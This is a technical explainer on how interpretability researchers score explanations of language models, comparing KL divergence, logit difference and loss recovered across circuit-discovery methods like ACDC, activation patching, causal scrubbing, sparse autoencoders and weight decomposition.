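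Many of these experiments use the indirect object identification task. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary met, Mary gave a book to" and should continue with "John", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, does this well. Each test sentence has a corrupted partner with different names, such as "When Alice and Bob met, Charlie gave a book to". This partner supplies the replacement signals for resampling ablation.

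### How ACDC searches for a circuit

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs (blocks that process each position in the text separately). An edge runs from one component to any later component that reads its output. Every component can read the output of all earlier ones, so GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. ACDC starts with all of them and works backwards from the output:

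1. Take the component nearest the output that the search hasn't yet covered.
2. Pick one edge leading into it, and overwrite the signal on that edge with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges deleted earlier stay overwritten too.
3. Run the reduced model on all the prompts and compute the mean KL divergence from the full model's output.
4. Delete the edge for good if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, τ. Otherwise restore it.
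5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

If Q is the reduced model's distribution before a deletion and Q′ its distribution afterwards, the condition for deleting the edge is

D(P||Q′) − D(P||Q) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence has already reached 0.20 nats. If cutting an edge raises it to 0.23, ACDC deletes the edge. If cutting the next one raises it from 0.23 to 0.60, ACDC keeps that edge. ACDC always deletes an edge if cutting it lowers the divergence.

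The threshold τ sets the trade-off between a small circuit and an accurate one. On indirect object identification, a τ of 0.0575 left nine of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, all of them part of a 26-head circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. With τ at 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges. Some came from heads in the 26-head circuit that the nine-head circuit lacked, but others came from several heads that the earlier researchers had not reported.

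The threshold τ only limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence. The final divergence must be less than τ times the number of deletions, but with about 32,000 edges and a τ of 0.0575, that limit is over 1,800 nats, which is too high to be useful. Researchers therefore have to measure the finished circuit's divergence separately, preferably on new prompts.

The result can also depend on the order of the search. Suppose two heads both carry the name "John" forward and either alone is enough. Cutting the first head tested changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it. Cutting the other would then ruin the prediction, so ACDC keeps it. The finished circuit has zero divergence but leaves out half of the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny network with this structure, and ACDC found only one of the two heads.

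### KL divergence against task scores

ACDC can use scores other than KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues compared KL divergence with the scores that earlier researchers had used for three behaviours with published circuits. For indirect object identification, this score was the logit difference between the two names. For Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it was the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. For Docstring, in which a four-layer model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, it was also a logit difference.

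They treated the published circuits as the right answer. For each value of τ, they computed the share of published edges and the share of all other edges that the search kept. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the search's performance across thresholds. An area of 1 means some threshold recovers the published circuit exactly, while a random ranking of edges would normally get about 0.5.

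They also ran two other search methods. Subnetwork Probing learns by gradient descent which components to keep. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by an estimate of how much each affects the score. These are the areas for edges, using corrupted prompts for the ablation:

| Search method | Score | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
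| ACDC | Task score | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork Probing | KL divergence | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Task score | 0.707 | 0.812 | 0.942 |
| HISP | KL divergence | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |
| HISP | Task score | 0.836 | 0.706 | 0.821 |

For ACDC, KL divergence did far better than the task score on two behaviours and slightly better on Docstring. According to the paper's text, however, Docstring is the exception, where ACDC works better with the task score. This holds for the paper's zero-ablation results, where the task score led by 0.929 to 0.906, but not for the results above.

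The advantage of KL divergence also depends on the search method. HISP did better with the task score than with KL divergence on all three behaviours, and Subnetwork Probing did marginally better with the task score on two of them. The evidence for using KL divergence with ACDC is therefore stronger than the evidence for using it in general.

Conmy and colleagues attribute ACDC's trouble with task scores to over-optimization. When maximizing logit difference, ACDC deletes any edge whose removal raises it, even if that edge is part of how the model works. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 4.11 on indirect object identification, which makes the right name about 60 times as likely as the wrong one. The search methods found some circuits with logit differences above 15, or more than three million to one. Such circuits describe the model badly even though they do the task very well.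 KL divergence penalizes this overconfidence because it is lowest when the circuit's output distribution matches the model's. HISP ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effects, so it doesn't favor removing the ones that hurt the task score, which may be why task scores worked better for it.

One fix is to look for a circuit that matches the model's logit difference instead of maximizing it, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. Whether ACDC kept a component depended on whether the circuit's logit difference was above or below the model's at that moment, and during one run of an early version the logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0.

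The published circuits are themselves an imperfect standard. Conmy and colleagues warn that they probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones, and the Docstring results support the warning:

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC with logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
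| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

When run by itself, the published circuit on average scores a wrong argument name above the correct one. The researchers who found the circuit had suggested its edges but had no software to test them one by one. ACDC's 34-edge circuit has a high area under the curve because it closely resembles the published circuit, but it predicts the model's output about as badly. The area therefore measures how closely a circuit agrees with earlier researchers' findings, which it can do without predicting the model well.

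To test the methods without relying on earlier circuits, Conmy and colleagues used induction, in which a model completes a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it continues with "ley"). They plotted each circuit's KL divergence on held-out text against its number of edges, and ACDC did slightly better than HISP and Subnetwork Probing above 20 edges. They also ran the searches on networks with shuffled weights, which have no induction mechanism to find. All three methods reached much lower divergences on the trained network, but HISP and Subnetwork Probing could also lower the divergence on the shuffled one, so part of a low score may come from the search itself.

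### Patching one component at a time

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend logit difference instead. Their experiments run in the opposite direction to ACDC's. Activation patching means copying an internal signal from one run of the model into another. ACDC copies corrupted signals into a normal run and looks for damage. Zhang and Nanda copy one normal signal into a corrupted run and look for recovery. This takes three runs:

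1. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the researcher stores the internal signals.
2. The corrupted run uses the altered prompt.
3. The patched run uses the altered prompt too, but with one component's signal restored from the clean run.

The patching effect is the change in a score between the corrupted run and the patched run. If r is the right answer to the original prompt and LD is the logit difference between r and the wrong answer, the effects are:

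| Score | Patching effect |
|---|---|
| Probability | P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r) |
| Logit difference | (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) |
| KL divergence | D(P_clean‖P_corrupted) − D(P_clean‖P_patched) |

Dividing the logit difference puts it on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The KL effect is the amount by which the patch reduces divergence from the clean output, so it is positive when the patch brings the output closer to the clean one.

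Zhang and Nanda applied all three to the attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 500 sentences for indirect object identification. To corrupt a sentence, they replaced the repeated name with the other one, so that "Mary gave a book to" became "John gave a book to" and the right answer changed to "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

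The published circuit includes two heads, labelled 10.7 and 11.10, that make the model worse at the task by lowering the score of the right name. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed 11.10. The three metrics had the same success rates on most of the circuit's other heads. Each found three of the four heads that suppress attention to the repeated name, one of the two induction heads, and neither of the two heads that detect the repetition.

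The probability metric missed head 11.10 because the original answer had an average probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so even a very harmful head couldn't lower it by more than three percentage points. Detection required a drop of at least 2.7 points, and 11.10 caused a drop of 2.2. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.05%. The probability metric then detected neither harmful head, but logit difference could still detect them.

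The choice of score also affects where in a sentence the model seems to retrieve a fact. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP signals in GPT-2 XL while it completed factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Someone using probability would conclude that the model retrieves the fact mainly at the last token of the subject, but the logit difference gives only slight evidence for that.

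Zhang and Nanda also call KL divergence a reasonable choice, so they disagree with Conmy and colleagues less than the two recommendations suggest. ACDC makes thousands of deletions in a row, so it has many chances to push a logit difference too high. That problem doesn't arise when measuring one patch at a time, because nothing is being optimized. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise computing several scores, trusting logit difference most when they disagree, and using KL divergence when the aim is to compare the full output. Heimersheim also co-wrote the ACDC paper.

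They also stress that the direction of patching matters. Copying corrupted signals into a clean run shows which components the behaviour needs, while copying clean signals into a corrupted run shows which are enough to restore it. If either of two heads is sufficient, restoring one at a time detects both, but damaging one at a time detects neither. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

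### What each score leaves out

Logit difference depends only on the logits of two tokens. Zhang and Nanda consider this a strength, and give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. That head is important for the sentence but does not affect the choice between John and Mary, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels its effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda add that logits suit the way these models compute. Each component adds to a running sum, so it can easily raise a logit difference by a fixed amount whatever the other components are doing. Its effect on a token's probability, however, depends on what that probability was to begin with. Adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40.

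The logit difference can also give a false positive. In the corrupted run, the model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that breaks the model will improve the logit difference. Suppose the clean run gives "John" 90% and "Mary" 10%, the corrupted run gives the reverse, and a patch damages the model so badly that it assigns equal probability to all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The logit difference rises from −2.2 to 0, which is halfway to the clean value, so the patch scores 0.5. The KL effect is −8.7 nats, because the output is now much further from the clean run than it was without the patch. Checking each answer's probability separately would also reveal the damage, since "John" has dropped from 10% to almost nothing.

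KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens but doesn't show whether a change helps or hurts the task. Suppose the correct answer is "John", and the full model gives "John" 80% and "Mary" 20%. Deleting a harmful head might raise "John" to 90%, and deleting a helpful one might lower it to 66.5%. Both deletions produce a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats. Treating them as equal is usually right for judging an explanation of the model, but working out what a particular head does requires knowing the direction of the change.

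Harmful heads can make the sign misleading when someone scores a whole circuit. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a circuit can appear to recover all of a model's performance by including half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Using KL divergence is a partial remedy. ACDC recovered the harmful heads with KL divergence, though only at very low thresholds, and didn't recover them at any threshold with logit difference.

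A circuit can also look closer to the model on one score than on another. When Conmy and colleagues ran the published circuit for indirect object identification, its logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the model's 4.11. Its KL divergence was 0.44 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance could be as high as 0.47. The circuit accounts for most of the model's preference between the two names, but its full next-word distribution could still be far from the model's.

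### Causal scrubbing and errors that cancel

A circuit shows which components matter but not what they do. Causal scrubbing, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests claims about what information each component carries. The researcher replaces a signal with its value on another input that, according to the claim, preserves the relevant information. If the claim is right, the replacement should not worsen the model's performance.

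Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". Ordinary ablation would overwrite everything outside this circuit, and causal scrubbing also overwrites signals within it. If the head passes on only the word "Nobel", its signal should be interchangeable with the one from "Nobel" followed by a random word. Likewise, the direct signal from "Peace" should be interchangeable with the one from a random word followed by "Peace". If "Prize" becomes less likely after these swaps, the signals carried information that is missing from the explanation.

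Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as running many simple causal scrubbing tests. In each test, the paths assumed to matter keep their original signal, and the rest get the corrupted one. The hypotheses tested never include the claim that two different inputs put the same information on a path that matters. Full causal scrubbing can test such claims, but the computation required grows quickly, because a branching network contains exponentially many paths and each needs part of a separate run.

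Researchers disagree about how to score the result. The usual approach compares the model's average loss before and after the swaps. A gap in loss isn't a KL divergence even on one input, and averaging also means that errors on different inputs can cancel.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and assigns 50% probability to the right one on each of two inputs. After scrubbing, it assigns the right answer 90% on the first input and 27.8% on the second. The loss falls from 0.693 nats to 0.105 on the first input and rises from 0.693 to 1.281 on the second, so the average is still 0.693 and the explanation looks perfect by that measure. The KL divergences are 0.511 and 0.110 nats, with an average of 0.310. They can't cancel because KL divergence is never negative.

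Supporters of average loss argue that KL divergence is too strict for some purposes. A researcher may want to know why a model does well on a validation set to predict whether it will do well elsewhere. If an omitted part of the network nudges predictions up on some inputs and down on others at random, it contributes nothing to the average, so an explanation of the average can leave it out.

Critics reply that if the swaps change the outputs, the explanation was wrong about what affects those outputs. They also doubt that the omitted part will stay harmless. A rule of thumb that makes no net difference on one set of inputs could be crucial on another, and a leftover memorized pattern that adds only noise to familiar inputs could ruin the predictions on new ones. An explanation scored by average loss could omit both, and so fail at the purpose its supporters intend. Allowing errors to cancel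 also makes it easier to pass off a mistaken explanation as correct apart from noise.

The right score depends on the claim. Average loss is a fair test of whether the components account for the model's average performance on a dataset, but a poor test of whether they produce the model's outputs, which requires comparing P and Q on each input before averaging. Average logit difference has the same weakness, since a value that is too high on one sentence can offset a value that is too low on another. An average of KL divergences can still be low when a few inputs have very large errors, but it can't be zero.

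### Normalized and directional KL in 2026

ACDC and the comparisons with logit difference date from 2023 and used models that were small even then. Two papers from 2026 still use both kinds of score, with changes. They also replace ACDC's one-at-a-time deletions with a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effect of every edge from a few passes through the model.

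Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trains a program by reinforcement learning to delete edges from GPT-2 small. The score for a circuit is

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model and KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is cut. A perfect match gets 1, an empty circuit gets 0, and anything worse than an empty circuit gets a negative score. With every edge carrying its corrupted value, the empty circuit simply reproduces the corrupted run. So f is the KL patching effect from 2023 divided by its largest possible value, just as Zhang and Nanda divide the logit difference.

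Normalizing makes behaviours easier to compare, but the score then depends on the corrupted prompts as well as the circuit. A divergence of 0.44 nats gives an f of 0.9 if the empty circuit's divergence is 4.4 nats, but only 0.5 if it is 0.88. A researcher could raise f without improving the circuit by choosing corrupted prompts that change the output more. Reporting the unnormalized divergence alongside f would prevent this confusion.

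Because its reward depends on f, the program might learn to get high scores with circuits that don't reflect how the model works. Khadka therefore adds three checks: whether the circuit contains the components that earlier researchers identified, whether removing it from the full model destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails. On seven behaviours that weren't used in training, the random circuits all scored 0.00. For the six behaviours with published components, each of the program's circuits contained all of those components or all but one.

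Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, address the missing sign. They study steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal signals to change its behaviour, and look for the edges that carry the effect. Here the "clean" run is the one with steering, and the "corrupted" run is the one without. They object to scoring an edge by how far patching it moves the output from the corrupted distribution, because the output could move away from the clean distribution as well. ACDC measures distance from the clean distribution, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly. Their alternative, directional KL, uses both distances:

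D(P_corrupted||P_patched) − D(P_clean||P_patched)

The score rises as the patched output moves away from the corrupted distribution and towards the clean one. Writing out the two divergences shows what it measures. The entropies of the clean and corrupted distributions don't depend on the patch, so they form a constant, and what remains is

Σ (P_clean(x) − P_corrupted(x)) log P_patched(x)

Directional KL weights each token's log-probability by the token's clean probability minus its corrupted probability. These weights add up to zero, so replacing the log-probabilities with logits gives the same result. If the clean run gives one token a probability of 1 and the corrupted run gives another token a probability of 1, the weights are 1 and −1, and directional KL is exactly the difference between the two tokens' logits. Otherwise, it is a weighted logit difference across all the tokens whose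 probabilities differ between the runs.

Unsurprisingly, then, the two scores gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues used each to find circuits in the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, then measured how much of the steering effect the circuits recovered. Directional KL was slightly better when they excluded positions where the clean and corrupted distributions were less than 1 nat apart, and slightly worse when they raised the cut-off to 5 nats. They kept logit difference as their main score because it is more widely used and the gaps in performance were small.

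Like logit difference, directional KL keeps rising if the patched output favours the clean answer more strongly than the clean run does, so its maximum isn't at the clean distribution. It can show which edges push the output in the right direction, but a search that maximized it could produce overconfident circuits, as ACDC did with task scores.

Khadka ranks edges mostly by logit difference to narrow the search to 3,000 candidates, then scores the circuits by normalized KL. Cheng and colleagues use logit difference for both steps. They call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the logit difference that steering produces, and reaching that threshold took about 10% of the edges in Gemma 2 2B. Unlike an f of 0.85, recovering 85% of the logit difference doesn't show how well the circuit reproduces the rest of the output distribution.

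## Experiments that replace activations or weights with a readable approximation

Some explanations rewrite a model's activations or weights as a sum of simpler units, each of which is supposed to have a meaning a person can name. Q is then the model's output distribution when it runs with the rewritten version inserted. A circuit leaves its components unchanged, so a researcher who finds that an attention head matters still has to work out what its output means.

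### How the rewriting works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal vector, x, in two steps:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The autoencoder first computes a strength for each of thousands of units and sets negative strengths to zero. It then adds up the units' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the activation vector x. Standard training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂, plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. An autoencoder for GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers, might describe each vector with 70 active units out of 46,000. Researchers interpret a unit by looking at the texts that activate it.

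A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input, so it can replace the MLP in the model's computation. Parameter decomposition rewrites the weight matrices as sums of very simple matrices and estimates which of these the model needs for each token.

### Loss recovered and KL after insertion

The most common score for an autoencoder is the loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

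loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's average loss on real text, H* is the loss with x̂ in place of x, and H₀ is the loss with x replaced by zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0.

The alternative is to compute D(P||Q) at each token, with Q taken from the run that uses x̂, and average the results. The two scores can give very different impressions. Here is a model completing "The ship sailed into the", with and without a reconstruction:

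| Next word | Model (P) | With reconstruction (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| harbour | 60% | 30% |
| port | 30% | 60% |
| storm | 10% | 10% |

If real texts continue in the proportions that the original model predicts, its loss is 0.898 nats and the modified model's is 1.106. Zeroing a vector in the middle of a network can severely damage its predictions. If the model then assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens, H₀ would be 10.82 nats and the loss recovered would be 97.9%, even though the reconstruction has swapped the two most likely words. The KL divergence is 0.208 nats and the TVD is 0.30.

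The score is high because the baseline is so poor. Against a better baseline with a loss of 1.5 nats, the same reconstruction would recover only 65%. Loss recovered also relies on a gap in loss on real text, and any such gap can be zero even when P and Q differ.

### Reconstruction errors and random errors

Training on squared error treats all errors of the same size as equally bad, but some may affect later layers strongly while others have little or no effect. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small. For each activation vector x, he picked a random vector at the same distance from x as the reconstruction x̂. He then replaced x with each of these two vectors in turn and measured the KL divergence from the model's original output.

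Over two million tokens, the reconstructions of the model's running sum produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. The whole distribution of divergences was higher, so a few extreme tokens didn't explain the gap. Gurnee concluded that autoencoders make systematic errors, and that reducing their squared error further might not make them more faithful.

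However, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) reports that two follow-up studies found the gap disappears when a different kind of perturbation replaces the random baseline. One likely reason is that a random direction in 768 dimensions lies mostly along directions that later layers hardly use, which would make Gurnee's random errors affect the model's output unusually little. His experiment is good evidence that squared error is a poor guide to KL divergence, but weaker evidence that autoencoder errors are peculiar.

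### Training an autoencoder on KL divergence

If the aim is a low KL divergence, an obvious step is to train for it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did so by dropping the squared error from the objective. They inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and adjusted the autoencoder to reduce the KL divergence between the modified and original outputs. The model's own weights stayed fixed. They call this end-to-end training. (Their formula lists Q before P, which normally means reverse KL. But the KL function in PyTorch, a popular software library for neural networks, takes its inputs in that order to compute the forward direction, so the notation doesn't settle which one they used.)

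Braun and colleagues suspected that standard autoencoders use units to represent patterns in the text that have little effect on the model's predictions. To test this, they compared three autoencoders, all inserted before layer 6, that increased the loss by roughly equal amounts. One was also trained to match the model's activations at later layers.

| Training objective | Active units per token | Units in use | Increase in loss (nats) |
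|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard autoencoder needed about two and a half times as many active units as the one trained on KL for the same increase in loss. With about 40 active units each, the standard version raised the original model's loss of 3.139 nats by 0.228, the KL version by 0.099, and the version trained on both KL and later activations by 0.124. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the standard version more units or twice as much data didn't noticeably improve it.

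These results support the suspicion about wasted units. They don't give the distance between P and Q, because Braun and colleagues trained on KL but compared losses.

### Producing the same output by another route

Braun and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a reconstruction trained on the output alone might produce the right output by sending different signals through the later layers.

Suppose a model's vector has one coordinate for dairy and another for breakfast, and a later layer adds twice each coordinate to the logit of "toast". After the word "butter", the model sets dairy to 1 and breakfast to 0. An autoencoder that instead outputs 0 for dairy and 1 for breakfast raises the logit of "toast" by the same amount. The KL divergence between the two output distributions is zero, but a researcher reading the active units would wrongly conclude that the model predicts "toast" because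 of breakfast rather than dairy.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. Braun and colleagues found that the autoencoder trained only on KL moved later-layer activations much further from the original model's than the standard one did, although both raised the loss by the same amount. When they retrained each type from a different random starting point, the standard type learned similar units both times, but the KL type learned quite different ones. The two KL sets predicted the model's output about equally well, but at most one of them can be the set of units that the model uses.

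Their remedy is to penalize differences in activations at every layer after the insertion. The objective becomes

KL + sparsity penalty + (β / number of later layers) × Σ‖â_k − a_k‖²

where a_k is the original activation at layer k, â_k is the activation in the modified model, and β sets the weight of the new term. In the toast example, the running sum carries both coordinates forward, so the swap would show up as an error at each later layer.

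The penalty worked well on the measures that had revealed the problem. Activations at the last few layers were about as close to the originals as with the standard autoencoder, and two training runs produced similar units. Reaching a given loss took about as many active units as with KL training alone.

But matching later activations doesn't prove that the units are the right ones. Some of the units found this way were very different from anything in the standard autoencoder, and Braun and colleagues couldn't tell which version is correct. They also admit that the extra term may bring back the kind of unit they set out to remove, one that matters little to the output. Separate training runs can also agree only partly. EleutherAI, a research group, paired up the units of separately trained autoencoders for an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small research model, and found one cluster of close matches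 and another of poor matches that an average similarity would hide.

### Adding KL at the end of training

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. He trained autoencoders on squared error as usual and switched to a mixture of squared error and KL for the last 25 million tokens, usually a few per cent of the total. The mixture gives the two terms equal weight by rescaling KL for every batch:

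½ (squared error + α × KL), where α = squared error / KL

The rescaling matters because the squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer.

The short final stage cut the increase in loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it took about half as long as training on the mixture from the start. It matched or beat that method when the autoencoder had 40, 80 or 160 active units, but did worse with 20.

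A simple correction applied to the autoencoder's output achieved about 60% of the gain from the final stage, but adding it to the final stage brought hardly any further improvement. Even a very restricted change to the autoencoder's weights achieved more than half of the gain. Karvonen infers that standard autoencoders share an error that is easy to correct. If so, a large drop in loss or KL divergence can come from fixing that error rather than from better units.

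He also ran the final stage on KL alone. The loss was nearly the same as with the mixture, but the squared error was much worse. Evidently, many different vectors can produce about the same output, so we can't tell from the output which one the model computes.

### Whether these scores predict usefulness

SAEBench tests whether autoencoders that preserve the model's predictions are also good for other things. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 of them, covering seven designs, and scored them on eight measures. One is loss recovered, and several others test whether the units separate concepts that ought to be separate:

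- RAVEL copies the values of selected units from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that was meant to detect people's professions but also picked up on gender. Deleting a few units should remove the influence of gender.
- Feature absorption looks for gaps in a unit's coverage. For example, a unit for mammals might stay silent on "pig" because a separate unit for pigs has taken over that case.

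Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific units together, did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of 40 to 200 active units, but scored lower on loss recovered than two other designs. Increasing the number of units from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered but worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues say that a good balance between sparsity and accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

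The oldest design had the worst loss recovered and also did worse than all the others on absorption, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal, so the results don't show that accuracy is irrelevant. Loss recovered is useful for identifying a poor autoencoder, but less useful for choosing between good ones. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on the smaller Pythia 160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and similar concepts less clearly.

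Karvonen's comparison of training methods is closer to a test of KL divergence, and it suggests the same conclusion. Autoencoders trained on the mixture from the start had similar losses to the others but did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption and spurious correlation removal. The short final stage improved RAVEL but harmed spurious correlation removal in the oldest design, and tended to do the reverse in another.

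Karvonen suggests two explanations for the poor results. The first is that training on KL requires processing text in order, so each batch contains related tokens, which may harm learning. Using batches 16 times larger in the final stage made little difference, which is some evidence against this explanation. The second is that the model's real units are tangled, so an autoencoder that captures them faithfully scores poorly on tests that reward clearly separated concepts.

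No one knows the true units of a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether the benchmarks or the autoencoders are at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits six SAEBench measures on a synthetic model whose signals are sums of about 16,000 known directions. The researchers can therefore calculate how well an autoencoder has recovered those directions and check whether the benchmark scores agree. They warn that a noisy benchmark can lead researchers to pursue changes that only look like improvements.

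### Replacement models

An autoencoder usually replaces the signal at one point in a model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced all of a model's MLPs at once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units reads the signal at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention layers.

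The researchers measured how often the replacement model's most likely token matched the original model's. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, which had 10 million units, the two matched on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. It is still a modest result for a transcoder whose average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%. Small errors build up because each layer receives input already distorted by errors in earlier layers.

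To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues instead use a local replacement model, which fixes the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. Goodfire, an interpretability company, explains that this model also adds the reconstruction error back at each layer, which restores the original MLP outputs.

The local replacement model includes correction terms that make its output match the original model's exactly, so the KL divergence between the two is zero by construction and is not evidence for the explanation. A transcoder that always output zeros would also get a perfect score, because the correction terms would then contain everything the MLPs had computed.

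Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much the output depends on the correction terms. They trace the influences on the output back to their sources and calculate the share that comes from the words of the prompt rather than from correction terms. On one example prompt, this share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer.

They also changed a signal inside both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The two models give identical outputs on the prompt when no signal is changed, so comparing P and Q in that case could not have revealed this disagreement.

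The cross-layer design can also oversimplify explanations. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain in which units for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer version merged these units into units at the first layer. This makes the explanation easier to read, but if the original model performs those steps, the explanation omits them.

### Decomposing the weights

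Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply KL divergence to a more demanding claim. They decomposed 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were used. Each subcomponent is a matrix that responds to one direction in its input and writes its output along another. A second network assigns every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 for each token, and on average only 205 subcomponents per token score above zero.

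To test the claim that the model doesn't need the unimportant subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. Unimportant subcomponents can then be on, off or anywhere in between, in any combination, and the KL divergence from the original output should stay small. Switching them all off together would be a simpler but weaker test, because two subcomponents with opposite effects could cancel out even if removing either one alone would change the output. They train on random combinations and on combinations that an optimizer has chosen to change the output as much as possible.

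They report the loss of several versions and the "pretraining compute recovered," which is the share of its training that the original model had completed when it first reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random combinations | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
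| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Compute recovered is a much stricter measure than loss recovered. Against a baseline of uniform guessing over the model's 50,277 tokens, which has a loss of 10.8 nats, the version with only the important subcomponents would have a loss recovered of 97%. Measured by compute recovered, it predicts text only as well as the original model did about 12% of the way through training. Late training improves loss only slightly, and a readable approximation can easily lose those improvements.

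The deliberately harmful combinations do more damage. The KL divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of optimization, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A uniform guess can't have a KL divergence above 10.8 nats with this vocabulary, so the worst combinations make the model confidently wrong. All the damage comes from subcomponents that the method had rated as less than fully important, so those ratings hold for typical combinations but not for all. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks wouldn't necessarily be desirable, though they regard the results at 160 steps or more as a clear failure.

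They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. For a given number of active units, the decomposition increased the loss less. But it had been trained on the model's output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations. When the researchers trained both for the same objective, the decomposition no longer had a clear advantage. It still held up better when the test objective differed from the training objective.

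### Whether people can read the units

KL divergence depends only on P and Q, not on the units that produced Q. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited units, only one of which is active at a time. It could store a separate unit for every vector and reconstruct each one perfectly. The KL divergence would be zero, but the list of units would be a copy of the data.

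Researchers therefore test readability separately. Braun and colleagues had one language model describe what activates a unit and another use the description to predict the unit's activations on other text, for about 200 units per autoencoder. Units from autoencoders trained on KL and later activations scored at least as well as units from standard autoencoders, and significantly better at two of the three layers when the autoencoders increased loss by similar amounts.

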